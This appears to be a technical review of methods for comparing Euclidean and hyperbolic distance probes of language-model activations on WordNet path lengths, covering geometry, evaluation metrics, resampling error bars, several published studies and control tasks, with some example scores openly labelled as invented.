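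If the probe predicts path length by squared distance, the last column should be 2, so the ratio of the distances themselves should be √2, or about 1.41. The children are already too far apart in the flat plane, and negative curvature pushes them further apart. A sphere would do better than either, and it gives exactly the right ratio when the links are about 1.47 times as long as its radius. Three-dimensional Euclidean space also gives this ratio, because the links to the three children can then be at right angles to each other.

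A path of four nodes, a–b–c–d, shows the same effect without any branching. With plain path lengths, the three sums of opposite pairs are:

- ad + bc = 3 + 1 = 4
- ac + bd = 2 + 2 = 4
- ab + cd = 1 + 1 = 2

The two largest sums of path lengths are equal, so Gromov δ, which is half the gap between them, is 0. But if a probe fits squared distance to path length, its distances should approximate the square roots of the path lengths. With exact square roots, the sums are 1.732 + 1 = 2.732, 1.414 + 1.414 = 2.828 and 2, so δ is 0.048 and the square roots are not the distances of a tree.

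If each of the three links becomes a chain of L links, δ grows by a factor of √L, reaching 0.15 on a path of 30 links. Hyperbolic space of any fixed curvature has a maximum δ, so it cannot hold the square roots of arbitrarily long path lengths. This removes the main theoretical reason to expect a good fit, but it doesn't rule one out for WordNet, whose paths are too short to reach the maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, at curvature −1.

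Squaring the distance affects training more than it affects the score. Suppose a Poincaré probe found Sarkar's layout, with hyperbolic distance almost exactly proportional to path length. Its Spearman correlation would be close to 1 whether or not we squared its output. But the squared distances of a 2-link path and a 20-link path would differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10, and the squared loss would penalise this heavily, so training would move the probe away from this layout. A fair test of hyperbolic space should therefore include a Poincaré probe trained on plain distance, even though such a probe is more sensitive to small errors in direction.

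### When curvature can still help

Even with a squared target, curvature can help when a node has many children and the probe has few dimensions. Suppose the root has 20 children, evenly spaced around it in the plane. Any two children are two links apart in the tree, so the squared distance between them should be twice that of a link. In the flat plane, it is only 0.10 times that of a link for adjacent children and 4 times for opposite children. In the hyperbolic plane with links of length 5, the ratio is 1.58 for adjacent children and still 4 for opposite ones. Neither plane is accurate, but the flat one makes some siblings almost indistinguishable.

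The benefit depends on link length. With links of length 1, adjacent children are at 0.13, hardly better than in the flat plane. A probe with curvature −1, a squared target and no output multiplier is in roughly this situation, because the squared length of each link must be about 1. A trained multiplier or curvature allows longer links.

Over longer paths, curvature matters even without a multiplier. Take two words 15 links below the root, on branches that split at the root. Their squared distance should be 30, and each should be √15, or about 3.9, from the root. In flat space, they have to be 90° apart at the root, so only four such branches fit around a circle. In hyperbolic space of curvature −1, they only need to be 37° apart, so nine fit. In both spaces, words on opposite sides of the circle would be too far apart, with a squared distance of 60 rather than 30.

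The need for hyperbolic space's extra room disappears as k increases. In k-dimensional flat space, k children can be exactly perpendicular to one another, and many more can be nearly so. If a node's children lie one unit from it in random directions, the squared distances between them average 2, with a standard deviation of 2/√k, which is 0.63 at k = 10 and 0.25 at k = 64. Based on geometry alone, a Poincaré probe with a squared target should have its best chance of outperforming a Euclidean probe at small k.

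### Free embeddings of WordNet

Free embeddings can test these expectations on the real taxonomy, though the published ones have a different training objective. Nickel and Kiela used the 82,115 WordNet nouns and 743,241 pairs, each consisting of a noun and one of its ancestors. For each pair, they sampled unrelated nouns and trained the embedding to place the noun closer to its ancestor than to the sampled nouns. They used plain distance for the Poincaré embedding and squared distance for the Euclidean one.

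Their main score was mean average precision, which is 100 if every related concept is nearer to a noun than every unrelated one. The table gives their results together with those of Bansal and Benton, who repeated the experiment with the released code:

| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, original | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Euclidean, repeated | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
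| Poincaré, original | 82.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Poincaré, repeated | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Lorentz, repeated | 87.4 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |

In the original results, a five-dimensional Poincaré embedding scored almost five times as high as a 200-dimensional Euclidean one. In the repeated experiment, the hyperbolic advantage was as large as before in 20 dimensions or fewer but disappeared by 50. At 50 dimensions, the Euclidean embedding was already ahead on a second measure, the average rank of a related concept, with 1.8 against 4.9 for the Poincaré embedding. The Euclidean score rose from 11.2 at 20 dimensions to 88.9 at 50, and Bansal and Benton had no results in between.

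The original Euclidean baseline seems to have failed because its vectors were limited in length. Nickel and Kiela told users of their code that they had regularised the Euclidean embeddings and that the scores improved when they stopped. Bansal and Benton suspected that the regularisation had kept the Euclidean points inside a ball of radius 1, which a Poincaré embedding requires but a Euclidean one does not. When they imposed that limit, the 200-dimensional score fell from 92.2 to 12.5, close to the original baseline's 16.8. With 100 dimensions, a maximum radius of 2 gave 38.3 and a maximum radius of 5 gave 92.3, as good as with no limit. Nickel and Kiela have not confirmed the details.

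A similar mistake would be easy to make with probes. If a Poincaré probe needs clipping or rescaling for numerical reasons, researchers should not apply the same step to the Euclidean probe.

The evidence is less clear for links that the embedding has not seen. Nickel and Kiela also held out some pairs and tested whether the embedding could predict them. The Poincaré embedding scored 82.5 with five dimensions, and the Euclidean one scored 49.0 with 200. Bansal and Benton did not repeat this test, so the Euclidean figure may have the same fault as the others. The test is also easier than the word split for probes, because the embedding had already seen the nouns and only the pairs were new.

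### Gains from optimisation alone

In *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, Nickel and Kiela (2018) trained the same kind of embedding as in the original experiment, but used the Lorentz model instead of the Poincaré ball. In two dimensions, the average rank of a related noun improved from 90.7 to 22.8, and the mean average precision rose from 11.8 to 30.5. The two models describe the same space, and the study chose settings for both methods from the same options, so the whole gain came from better optimisation.

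The gain was smaller in higher dimensions. With ten, the score rose from 86.5 to 92.8. Bansal and Benton, who tuned the learning rate separately for each model, found almost no difference with ten dimensions (88.7 and 88.6) and only a small one with five, but they did not test two dimensions.

Even the better two-dimensional score is far below what is possible in the hyperbolic plane. De Sa and colleagues' construction reached a mean average precision of 98.9 for WordNet in two dimensions, using almost 500 bits per coordinate. Low scores at very small k therefore don't reliably indicate the capacity of hyperbolic space.

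Dhingra, Shallue and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces*, changed only how the training represents each point. They stored a direction and an unrestricted number, which a sigmoid function turned into a distance from the centre, so that the standard Adam optimiser could train the embedding without pushing points back into the ball. The geometry and the objective stayed essentially the same, but the scores changed:

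| Dimensions | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 82.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| Direction and length | 73.6 | 87.5 | 81.8 |

The largest difference is almost 9 points, and neither method is always better. Random variation is a less likely explanation for differences of this size, because when Bansal and Benton trained their 50-dimensional embeddings three times each, the scores had a standard deviation of less than half a point. A Poincaré probe also maps an unrestricted vector into the ball, so its score may similarly depend on the choice of map.

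### Ranking ancestors is not path length

None of these WordNet scores measures how well an embedding preserves path lengths, and an embedding that preserved them perfectly would have a mean average precision well below 100. Mean average precision is higher when a word is nearer to its ancestors in the taxonomy than to other words. In WordNet, dog is at least 8 links from its ancestor entity but only 4 from cat, which is not an ancestor. An embedding that preserved path lengths would put dog much nearer to cat than to entity, and many cases like this would lower its score.

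De Sa and colleagues had to change the tree to deal with this. They propose doubling the length of the links at each level down from the root, so that a noun's ancestors are nearer to it than any other noun is. If a link from the root has length 1, a link ten levels further down has length 1,024. Two siblings at the bottom are then further from each other than either is from the root.

The 50 dimensions at which Euclidean embeddings caught up do not predict how many a distance probe needs, because the figure comes from a task that requires a different arrangement of the nouns and from embeddings that could place each noun freely. A much better reference would be a free embedding trained on the path lengths of the pruned tree, with the same loss and values of k as the probes. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for WordNet.

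## Comparing the two probes across dimensions

Hyperbolic space should help most when a probe has few coordinates, so a test at a single dimension k could show a large advantage or none. A useful comparison therefore varies k. It also covers both targets, because squaring the distance changes which geometry should fit a tree better.

### The protocol

The experiment crosses two geometries (Euclidean and Poincaré) with two targets (distance or squared distance equal to path length) at k = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Each of the 28 resulting kinds of probe is trained with five random seeds, for a total of 140 training runs per layer. All runs use the same centred activations, training pairs, split by word and pruned tree. The pruning keeps the deepest route for each noun, as Nava and Wyart do with WordNet.

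Training the Euclidean and Poincaré probes on the same target, either distance or squared distance, shows the effect of curvature, while using the better target for each shows which probe needs fewer dimensions. Anyone replicating an earlier study should check which target it used, since descriptions vary. For example, *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) writes Hewitt and Manning's probe with a square root, although Hewitt and Manning trained it on squared distance.

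Both probes must have the same dimension k to be compared. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) uses 10-dimensional hyperbolic and 128-dimensional Euclidean embeddings of WordNet as baselines for its method. Those choices may be reasonable for its purpose, but we can't tell from them how many dimensions either geometry needs.

The two kinds of probe should also get equal tuning. Limisiewicz and Mareček started training at a learning rate of 0.02, twenty times the rate Hewitt and Manning used for a very similar probe, so one fixed rate could easily suit one geometry and not the other. Each of the 28 probes could be trained with eight settings and the best one chosen on validation words.

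The probes' tuning budgets usually differ because the Poincaré probe has a curvature to set. If a researcher tries four fixed curvatures and reports the best result, the Poincaré probe gets four attempts for every Euclidean one. The best of four equally good runs is on average about one standard deviation above their mean, so noise alone can give the Poincaré probe a small advantage. Learning the curvature during training avoids this. Otherwise, the Euclidean probe should be tried with four times as many of its own settings.

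### What each score hides

The binary tree with 1,024 leaves, in which most random pairs are far apart, is also a good test case for the scores.

Spearman correlation depends heavily on how the pairs are sampled. For example, a hypothetical probe that distinguishes only which side of the root each leaf is on would output one number for pairs on the same side and a larger one for the rest. It would score 0.94 on random pairs, but 0.52 on a sample with equal numbers of pairs at each path length.

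Ties also limit the correlation, because path lengths are whole numbers and many pairs share one, while a probe's outputs almost never tie. If p is the share of pairs at each path length, a probe without ties can score at most √(1 − Σp³). This maximum is 0.93 for the random pairs of leaves, so a probe with tiny errors everywhere would score slightly below the crude probe that distinguishes only the two sides of the root. On the balanced sample the maximum is 0.995.

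**Normalised stress** measures error in links. It is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared path lengths:

stress = Σ (predicted − true)² / Σ true²

Some authors take the square root of the stress. A stress of zero is perfect, but a probe can have low stress without distinguishing between pairs. A probe that outputs 18 for every random pair of leaves has a stress of only 0.02, because the path lengths hardly vary. On the balanced sample, the best constant prediction has a stress of 0.21. Reporting this constant baseline beside the probe's score makes the score easier to interpret. Long paths also dominate stress, since a 10% error on a path of 20 links counts a hundred times as much as a 10% error on a path of 2.

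**Distortion** is based on the ratio of predicted to true path length. Worst-case distortion is the largest ratio divided by the smallest, so two bad pairs out of half a million can determine it. Average distortion is steadier but gives a lot of weight to short paths, where predicting 3 for a path length of 2 is 50% too high. Some studies call the average absolute error "distortion," in which case a perfect probe scores 0 instead of 1. For both stress and distortion, the prediction is the output trained to match path length, so a squared-distance probe should be scored on its squared distance.

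**Recovery of direct hypernym links** tests local structure. For each test word, the researcher ranks all other words by predicted distance and checks how high the words one link away rank. The score should count links in both directions, since path length does not show which of two neighbours is the hypernym.

If a quarter of the words are held out for this test, a given hypernym of a test word has only about a one in four chance of also being in the test set. Ranking training words alongside test words solves that, but links to training words may be easier to recover, so these links and those between test words need separate scores. Link recovery also doesn't measure whether long distances are right. A probe could place every noun near the right neighbours and still get the distance between animals and vehicles wrong.

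Reporting only one of these scores is risky because they can disagree, as correlation and edge recovery did for Auyespek and colleagues.

### Error bars

A test set of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs, but they are far from independent. If the probe misplaces "corgi", all 999 pairs that include it are likely to be wrong. Error bars that treat pairs as independent will therefore be much too narrow.

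A simple model shows how much too narrow. Suppose the error on a pair is the sum of a term for each of the two words, with variance w, and a term specific to the pair, with variance s. For n words, the variance of the average error is

4w/n + 2s/(n(n − 1))

Resampling pairs estimates the variance of the mean error as roughly (2w + s) divided by the number of pairs, where w is the variance of each word's term and s is the remaining variance in a pair's error. If the word terms account for only 20% of the variance in pair errors, the true standard error with 1,000 words is 0.020 times the standard deviation of a pair's error. Resampling pairs would give 0.0014 times that standard deviation, about 14 times too small.

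The remedy is to resample words:

1. Draw 1,000 test words at random with replacement.
2. Form all the pairs among them, leaving out any pair of a word with itself.
3. Score both probes on those pairs and record the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Both probes should be scored on the same draw of words because some sets of words are harder for any probe. Synonyms should be drawn together because they may share errors. Words from the same branch may also share errors, so the procedure is worth repeating by drawing whole branches at a time.

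Limisiewicz and Mareček report a spread of ±0.008 over six training runs for their standard WordNet distance probe. This indicates how much the score would change if they retrained the probe, but not if they used other words.

*When Structure Matters* compares 20-dimensional Poincaré and Euclidean free embeddings, trained on an English wordnet and tested on English and Chinese ones. On the Chinese test, the Poincaré embedding's mean reciprocal rank (a score for finding the right hypernym, where 1 is perfect) was 0.030, against 0.012 for the Euclidean one. The paper reports an effect size of 34 standard deviations, with error bars taken from the last ten checkpoints of training. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same embedding, so the large effect size mainly shows that training had settled down.

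### One summary figure, and an invented example

The main result is a curve for each probe. To summarize a curve in one number, a researcher can report k₉₅, the smallest k at which the probe reaches 95% of the best score achieved by any probe in the comparison. If each probe were measured against its own best score instead, one that never exceeded 0.40 might look very efficient for reaching 0.38 with four coordinates.

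The scores below are invented. They are Spearman correlations on held-out words, for probes with the squared target:

| k | Euclidean (invented) | Poincaré (invented) | Difference, with 95% interval (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) |
| 32 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
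| 64 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| 128 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

At k = 4 the Poincaré probe is clearly better than the Euclidean probe, and the interval for the difference is far from zero. The Euclidean probe needs about eight coordinates to match it. Four hyperbolic coordinates are still much less accurate than 64 of either kind, at 0.51 against 0.69.

The best score is 0.70, so the threshold for k₉₅ is 0.665. The Poincaré probe passes it at k = 32 and the Euclidean probe at k = 64. The Poincaré probe again appears to need half as many dimensions, but this depends on a difference of 0.01 in score at k = 32, which could be noise. Because k doubles at each step, a small change in score can double k₉₅, so the word resampling should recompute k₉₅ on every draw and report its range.

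The two probes tie at k = 64, and the interval for their difference is narrow enough to make a true difference larger than about 0.03 unlikely in either direction. If the interval had been −0.15 to 0.15, the experiment would have been too small to support that conclusion.

These results would justify using a Poincaré probe to map the taxonomy in four coordinates. They would not show that the activations are hyperbolic, since Bansal and Benton found the same pattern without a language model. The tie at 64 coordinates would not show that the activations are flat either, because both spaces may have enough dimensions to fit the path lengths.

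### A reasoning probe with a chain as its target

The most striking published gap between the two geometries in recent language models comes from *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper. Its author gives the numbers in a blog post, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*. The probes had k = 5, with the curvature fixed at −0.5, and predicted differences in reasoning depth on 1,000 logic problems from a dataset called PrOntoQA. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. These are the results at layer 27, the last one tested:

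| | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, correlation | 0.955 | 0.488 |
| Hyperbolic, correlation | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Euclidean, average absolute error | 0.139 | 0.562 |
| Hyperbolic, average absolute error | 0.104 | 0.090 |

On the DeepSeek model, the Euclidean probe scored about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21, then 0.842 at layer 23, 0.906 at layer 25 and 0.488 at layer 27. The hyperbolic probe stayed above 0.90 throughout.

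The problems are linear chains with depths from 1 to 5. A Euclidean line can represent the distances between five points in a chain exactly, so the extra room in hyperbolic space doesn't help. The hyperbolic probe's best solution is also a line. For points on a straight line through the centre of the ball, the hyperbolic law of cosines reduces to adding or subtracting radii, so the two probes make identical predictions up to scale.

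The post recognises that both geometries can represent the target exactly and concludes that the advantage "has to come from the representation structure itself". Exact representation in both geometries does rule out the explanation that trees need room to branch, but several explanations besides hyperbolic activations remain. The most mundane is that the Euclidean probe trained badly on the final layer. The recovery between layers 23 and 25 fits with unstable training. The post also mentions two steps that stabilise the probe numerically, but doesn't make clear whether both geometries used them.

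A linear regression from activations to depth would test this. Using its weights as a one-row matrix B gives a Euclidean probe whose distances are the differences in predicted depth, and a five-dimensional probe can always reproduce those distances. If the regression works at layer 27, a good Euclidean solution existed and training missed it. If it fails, depth is not a linear function of the activations there, and the hyperbolic probe is probably benefiting from being non-linear. The next control would then be a non-linear Euclidean probe, which closed the gap for Chen and colleagues on BERT.

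The post's explanation is compression. Between layers 25 and 27 of the DeepSeek model, the effective number of dimensions fell from 45.5 to 25.8, and the variance of the activation lengths rose from 39.7 to 124.4. Neither change seems large enough to make a Euclidean probe fail. A chain needs only one dimension, and a variance of 124.4 means a standard deviation of about 11, or 1.4% of the average length of 782.

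The test may also have been too easy to show a difference between the geometries in most layers. If the pairs are drawn from problems spread evenly over the five depths, ties limit the correlation to 0.970. The hyperbolic probe's 0.967 and the Euclidean probe's 0.97 in the earlier layers are both close to that limit.

The choice of token affected the score as much as the choice of geometry did. In another experiment, at layer 27 of the DeepSeek model, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on words that mark reasoning ("wait", "therefore"), 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on an average over all tokens. The post does not reconcile these scores with its headline figure of 0.967.

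A PrOntoQA problem can also contain rules that do not lead to the conclusion, so the model may represent a branching search even though the correct proof is a chain. This branching cannot be identified from depth labels. *H-Probes* used branching trees and models from the same DeepSeek family. Its five-dimensional Euclidean probes worked best in the middle-to-late layers, and probes trained on trees one or two levels deep still ranked distances well in trees of three or four levels. The study had no hyperbolic probe, but adding one would allow a much better comparison of the two probes than the chains do.

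### Prototypes for styles of painting

Flo and Grossmann (2026), in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, come closer to the protocol above, though they use images. They classify 81,446 paintings into 27 styles, using fixed features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. A small non-linear network maps each painting's features into Euclidean space or the Poincaré ball, where each style has a learned point called a prototype. The predicted style is the one with the nearest prototype. During training, a penalty pulls the distances between prototypes towards path lengths in a family tree of styles.

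Across 150 fits with 2 to 64 dimensions, the hyperbolic version captured local structure better. With eight dimensions, it placed 19.5% of a painting's sibling styles among its five nearest neighbours, compared with 14.9% for the Euclidean version and 16.0% for the raw CLIP features. The Euclidean version was better at classification. In its best configuration it classified 65.9% of paintings correctly, compared with 60.6% for the hyperbolic version in its own best configuration.

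Neither geometry was clearly better on the tree as a whole. The correlation between prototype distances and path lengths did not differ consistently between the two (p = 0.68), and average distortion was slightly lower in Euclidean space. When Flo and Grossmann replaced their tree with one computed from image features, which geometry had the higher correlation depended on the image model. Reporting only sibling recall, or only distortion, would have made one geometry look better overall.

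With two dimensions, the Euclidean version had better local recall, at 22.1% to about 19%. The hyperbolic version pulled ahead as dimensions increased, because Euclidean recall fell to 14.2% at 64 dimensions while hyperbolic recall stayed about the same. This pattern doesn't fit the argument about room. Flo and Grossmann suggest that the Euclidean version used its extra dimensions to spread the styles apart for classification. A distance probe has no classification task, so this effect may not carry over.

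The hyperbolic probe's average advantage of 8.7 percentage points also needs careful interpretation, because it is larger than the gap at any dimension in the paper's main curves, which reaches about 5 points. The average uses the best of four curvatures for each comparison, and the difference probably arises because "best" there means best at recall. With eight dimensions, choosing the curvature for recall raises the hyperbolic score from 19.5% to 23.0%. The Euclidean probe had no equivalent choice. The p-value below 0.0001 comes from 18 combinations of dimension and seed, so it suggests that the result would hold after retraining, but not that it would hold for other styles or trees.

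### No direct comparison on WordNet

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to train Euclidean and hyperbolic probes on the same language model activations to predict WordNet path lengths. Existing comparisons of the two geometries either probe activations for grammar or reasoning, or use WordNet without a language model. The probes that predict WordNet path lengths from activations, including the multilingual ones of Limisiewicz and Mareček, are all Euclidean.

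Limisiewicz and Mareček's Euclidean rotation-and-scaling probe fell below 95% of its best score between 92 and 60 dimensions, which suggests that k₉₅ for BERT-large lies in that range, or lower if their sparsity penalty reduced the smaller probes' scores. A hyperbolic probe that reached the same score with 16 or 32 coordinates would be substantially smaller. However, their training and test sentences shared many words, so the Euclidean curve should be measured again on held-out words before a Poincaré probe is compared with it.

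The comparison needs little compute. Each of their distance probes took about five minutes to train on one consumer graphics card, so the 140 runs for one layer would take about 12 hours, plus tuning.

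## Separating the probe's capacity from the model's geometry

If a Poincaré probe outscores a Euclidean probe at the same k, there are three likely explanations: it memorised its training words better, it fitted a flat layout of the taxonomy into fewer coordinates, or concepts are arranged hyperbolically in the activations. Only the third would be a fact about the language model's geometry, and most standard controls can rule out only memorisation.

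### When a word can go anywhere

Suppose that a probe trains on 1,000 words, with one activation of 4,096 numbers for each. The activations form the columns of a matrix H with 4,096 rows and 1,000 columns. If no column is a weighted sum of the others, the columns are linearly independent and HᵀH has an inverse. Now choose any position in k dimensions for each word and write these positions as the columns of a matrix Y. The linear map

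B = Y(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

gives BH = Y, so it sends every word exactly to its chosen position.

Y can hold any positions, so a researcher could train a free embedding of the 1,000 synsets, copy its positions into Y and obtain a probe with the same training loss. No probe can do better than the best free embedding, because a probe also assigns each word a position, so the two have the same best training loss. This also holds in hyperbolic space, since the exponential map can reach every point in the ball. Comparing the Euclidean and hyperbolic probes on their training words therefore amounts to comparing two free embeddings of the taxonomy, and random vectors would give the same result as the language model's activations.

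With k = 10, the map has 40,960 entries and must satisfy only 10,000 equations, one for each coordinate of each word. Many maps therefore give the training words the same positions but place new words differently. The map above sends a new word with activation h to Y(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀh. This is a weighted sum of the training words' positions, with weights that depend on how h relates to the training activations. The language model therefore affects the score on new words even when it has no effect on the training score.

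Subtracting the mean activation makes the 1,000 columns sum to zero, so they are no longer linearly independent. A linear map can then produce only arrangements centred on the origin. This does not affect the Euclidean probe, and a trained offset removes the restriction for the Poincaré probe.

With 10,000 words, the same map has 40,960 entries for 100,000 coordinates, so it cannot place every word freely, though it can still memorise part of the taxonomy. Using several sentences per word protects against memorisation less than the number of vectors suggests. Five sentences for each of 1,000 words produce 5,000 vectors, which is more than the 4,096 activation dimensions, but the five vectors for "dog" are similar, so a probe may still be able to place them all near one chosen point.

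### The Euclidean probe as a special case

A Poincaré probe with trained curvature has another built-in advantage. It turns into the Euclidean probe as its curvature approaches zero, so at its optimum it fits the training data at least as well as the Euclidean probe does.

With a trained curvature or output multiplier, a hyperbolic probe can always fit its training data at least as well as a Euclidean one. A lower training loss is therefore weak evidence for hyperbolic structure, and a higher one shows that training stopped short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues fixed the curvature at −1 and used no multiplier, so this guarantee does not cover their loss. It does cover the best rank correlation their probe could reach on its training data, because multiplying every distance by the same number does not change their order.

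Extra flexibility can lower a probe's score on held-out words. A higher score for the Poincaré probe on those words is therefore better evidence than a higher score on the training words that it has found a general pattern, but that pattern could still be a flat layout.

### What the controls can distinguish

The table shows the expected result of each control under each of the three explanations. "Lead" means the Poincaré probe's score minus the Euclidean probe's score at the same k.

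| Control | Memorisation | Better read-out of a flat layout | Hyperbolic activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control taxonomy, familiar words | Lead as large as on the real taxonomy | Smaller lead | Smaller lead |
| Random vectors or untrained network, training words | Lead as large as with real activations | Smaller lead | Smaller lead |
| Held-out words or subtrees | No lead | Lead remains | Lead remains |
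| Static word embeddings, held-out words | No lead | Lead, if they carry the taxonomy | Lead only if they are hyperbolic too |
| Description length | Little or no saving | Saving after few words | Saving after few words |
| Nonlinear flat probe or spherical probe | May match the Poincaré probe | May match the Poincaré probe | Falls short of the Poincaré probe |
| Flat tree planted in artificial vectors, held-out words | No lead | Lead | No lead |

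The last two columns are the same in four of the seven rows. Those four controls are still worth running, but passing them does not show that the activations are hyperbolic.

Testing on held-out words prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising word positions. Holding out whole subtrees also prevents it from relying on a new word's close relatives in the training data. If the Poincaré probe outperforms the Euclidean probe on new words but not on new subtrees, it has probably learned where particular branches go rather than a general layout.

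### Control taxonomies and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method behind the control taxonomy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained classifiers to recover parts of speech from the first contextual layer of ELMo. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag in every sentence, so a classifier could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word.

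Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task:

| Classifier | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered selectivity by 21.5. The gain in accuracy could easily have come from the classifier's greater ability to memorise.

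For a taxonomy, the researcher shuffles the words over the nodes once and trains both probes on the result. The difference between their selectivities is

(Poincaré real − Poincaré control) − (Euclidean real − Euclidean control)

The difference in selectivity between the two probes equals the Poincaré probe's lead on the real taxonomy minus its lead on the control. As an invented example, suppose that at k = 4 the Poincaré probe scores 0.62 on the real taxonomy and 0.30 on the control, while the Euclidean probe scores 0.52 and 0.22. Their selectivities are 0.32 and 0.30, a difference of only 0.02, because 0.08 of the Poincaré probe's 0.10 lead also appears on the control, where the words are in the wrong places. We would expect this pattern at small k if the probes are memorising, because hyperbolic space can fit more of any tree, including a shuffled one.

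The control needs test words that the probe saw in training, either in new sentences or in new pairs. Hewitt and Liang point out that the share of familiar words in the test set limits the control score. If every test word were new, both probes would score about zero on the shuffled taxonomy, so selectivity would roughly equal the score on the real taxonomy.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also report selectivity, which is the score on the real task minus the score on their random trees. For WordNet distance, their standard probe has a selectivity of 0.816 − 0.242 = 0.574. The version with rotation and scaling is slightly more selective, at 0.803 − 0.220 = 0.583, despite its lower WordNet score. However, they tested the real task on held-out sentences and the random trees on training sentences, and the random trees cannot reveal whether a probe has memorised word positions. Memorising did use more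 dimensions, since the probe kept 399 for random distances and 263 for WordNet distances.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, decided against using selectivity for parse trees because control tasks assign outputs to individual words, and a parse tree depends on the whole sentence. A taxonomy avoids this problem because the path length between two synsets is the same in every sentence.

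A control score also depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear classifier was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first, at 26.0 against 31.4. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes random tags easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control score reflects only the probe. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Comparing both geometries on the same layer avoids much of this difficulty, because word identity is equally available to both probes.

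One shuffle could be unusually easy or hard to fit, so it is better to average over several. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten shuffles across three trained copies of each model. On a task with two equally likely answers, the average control accuracies stayed between 0.498 and 0.502.

More restricted shuffles can test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict from a model's intermediate states whether the model can recover the right answer. Success depends partly on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

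A taxonomy study could likewise shuffle words only within broad branches such as animals and artefacts. The probe could still get the broad categories right, so its selectivity would measure only the finer structure. Shuffling words only with others of similar frequency would test whether the Poincaré probe relies on general terms being common.

### Inputs without a trained model

Giving each word a random vector shows how well a probe can fit the taxonomy when its inputs contain no information about meaning. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the representations and randomising the targets are equivalent controls. In a taxonomy, for example, shuffling the words' positions in the tree has the same effect as shuffling their activations. Random vectors change more, because they also remove the similarities among the activations.

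An untrained network has the language model's architecture but random weights. Its activations still reflect spelling and word order. "Blackbird" and "bird" may share a token, for example, so even on this baseline a probe may place a few held-out words correctly. If the Poincaré probe beat the Euclidean probe by as much on the untrained network as on the trained model, that would suggest the advantage comes from the probe or from spelling, not from anything the model learned.

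Static word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector, are a harder baseline because they already encode some of the taxonomy. If the Poincaré probe outperforms the Euclidean probe by as much on these embeddings as on a language model's middle layers, the layers are not needed to explain the advantage. It could come from the probe or from a geometry that both kinds of vector acquire from training on text.

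*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) formalises this kind of comparison. Its measure, gain, is how much more information a contextual activation carries about a property than the word's identity does. When the researchers estimated gain for parts of speech, BERT beat the word-level baseline in only five of eleven languages. For a pair of words that each have a single WordNet sense, gain must be zero, because the words' identities fully determine their path length. A language model can instead contribute an arrangement of words that lets a probe generalise to new ones, so the test has to use held-out words.

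Chen and colleagues tried both probes on static embeddings in a separate experiment that classified film reviews as positive or negative. On GloVe, the Poincaré probe was 76.7% accurate and the Euclidean probe 75.9%. The Poincaré probe led by 3.2 points on BERT-base's layer 9 but by only 0.7 on layer 10, about the same as on GloVe. With 1,067 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of a little over one point, so this experiment can't establish whether the lead is specific to BERT.

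### Counting the effort

Two probes can reach similar scores with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. The total accounts for the probe itself, either by counting the bits needed to describe it or through the amount of data needed to train it.

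Their online version is the easier one to use:

1. Send a small first block of labels without any help from a probe.
2. Train the probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one.
3. Retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data runs out.

A probe that predicts well after a few examples produces a short code. In a repeat of the ELMo experiment, a two-layer classifier reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The code for the real tags was 96 kilobits long, while the code for the random tags was 515 kilobits, more than five times as long.

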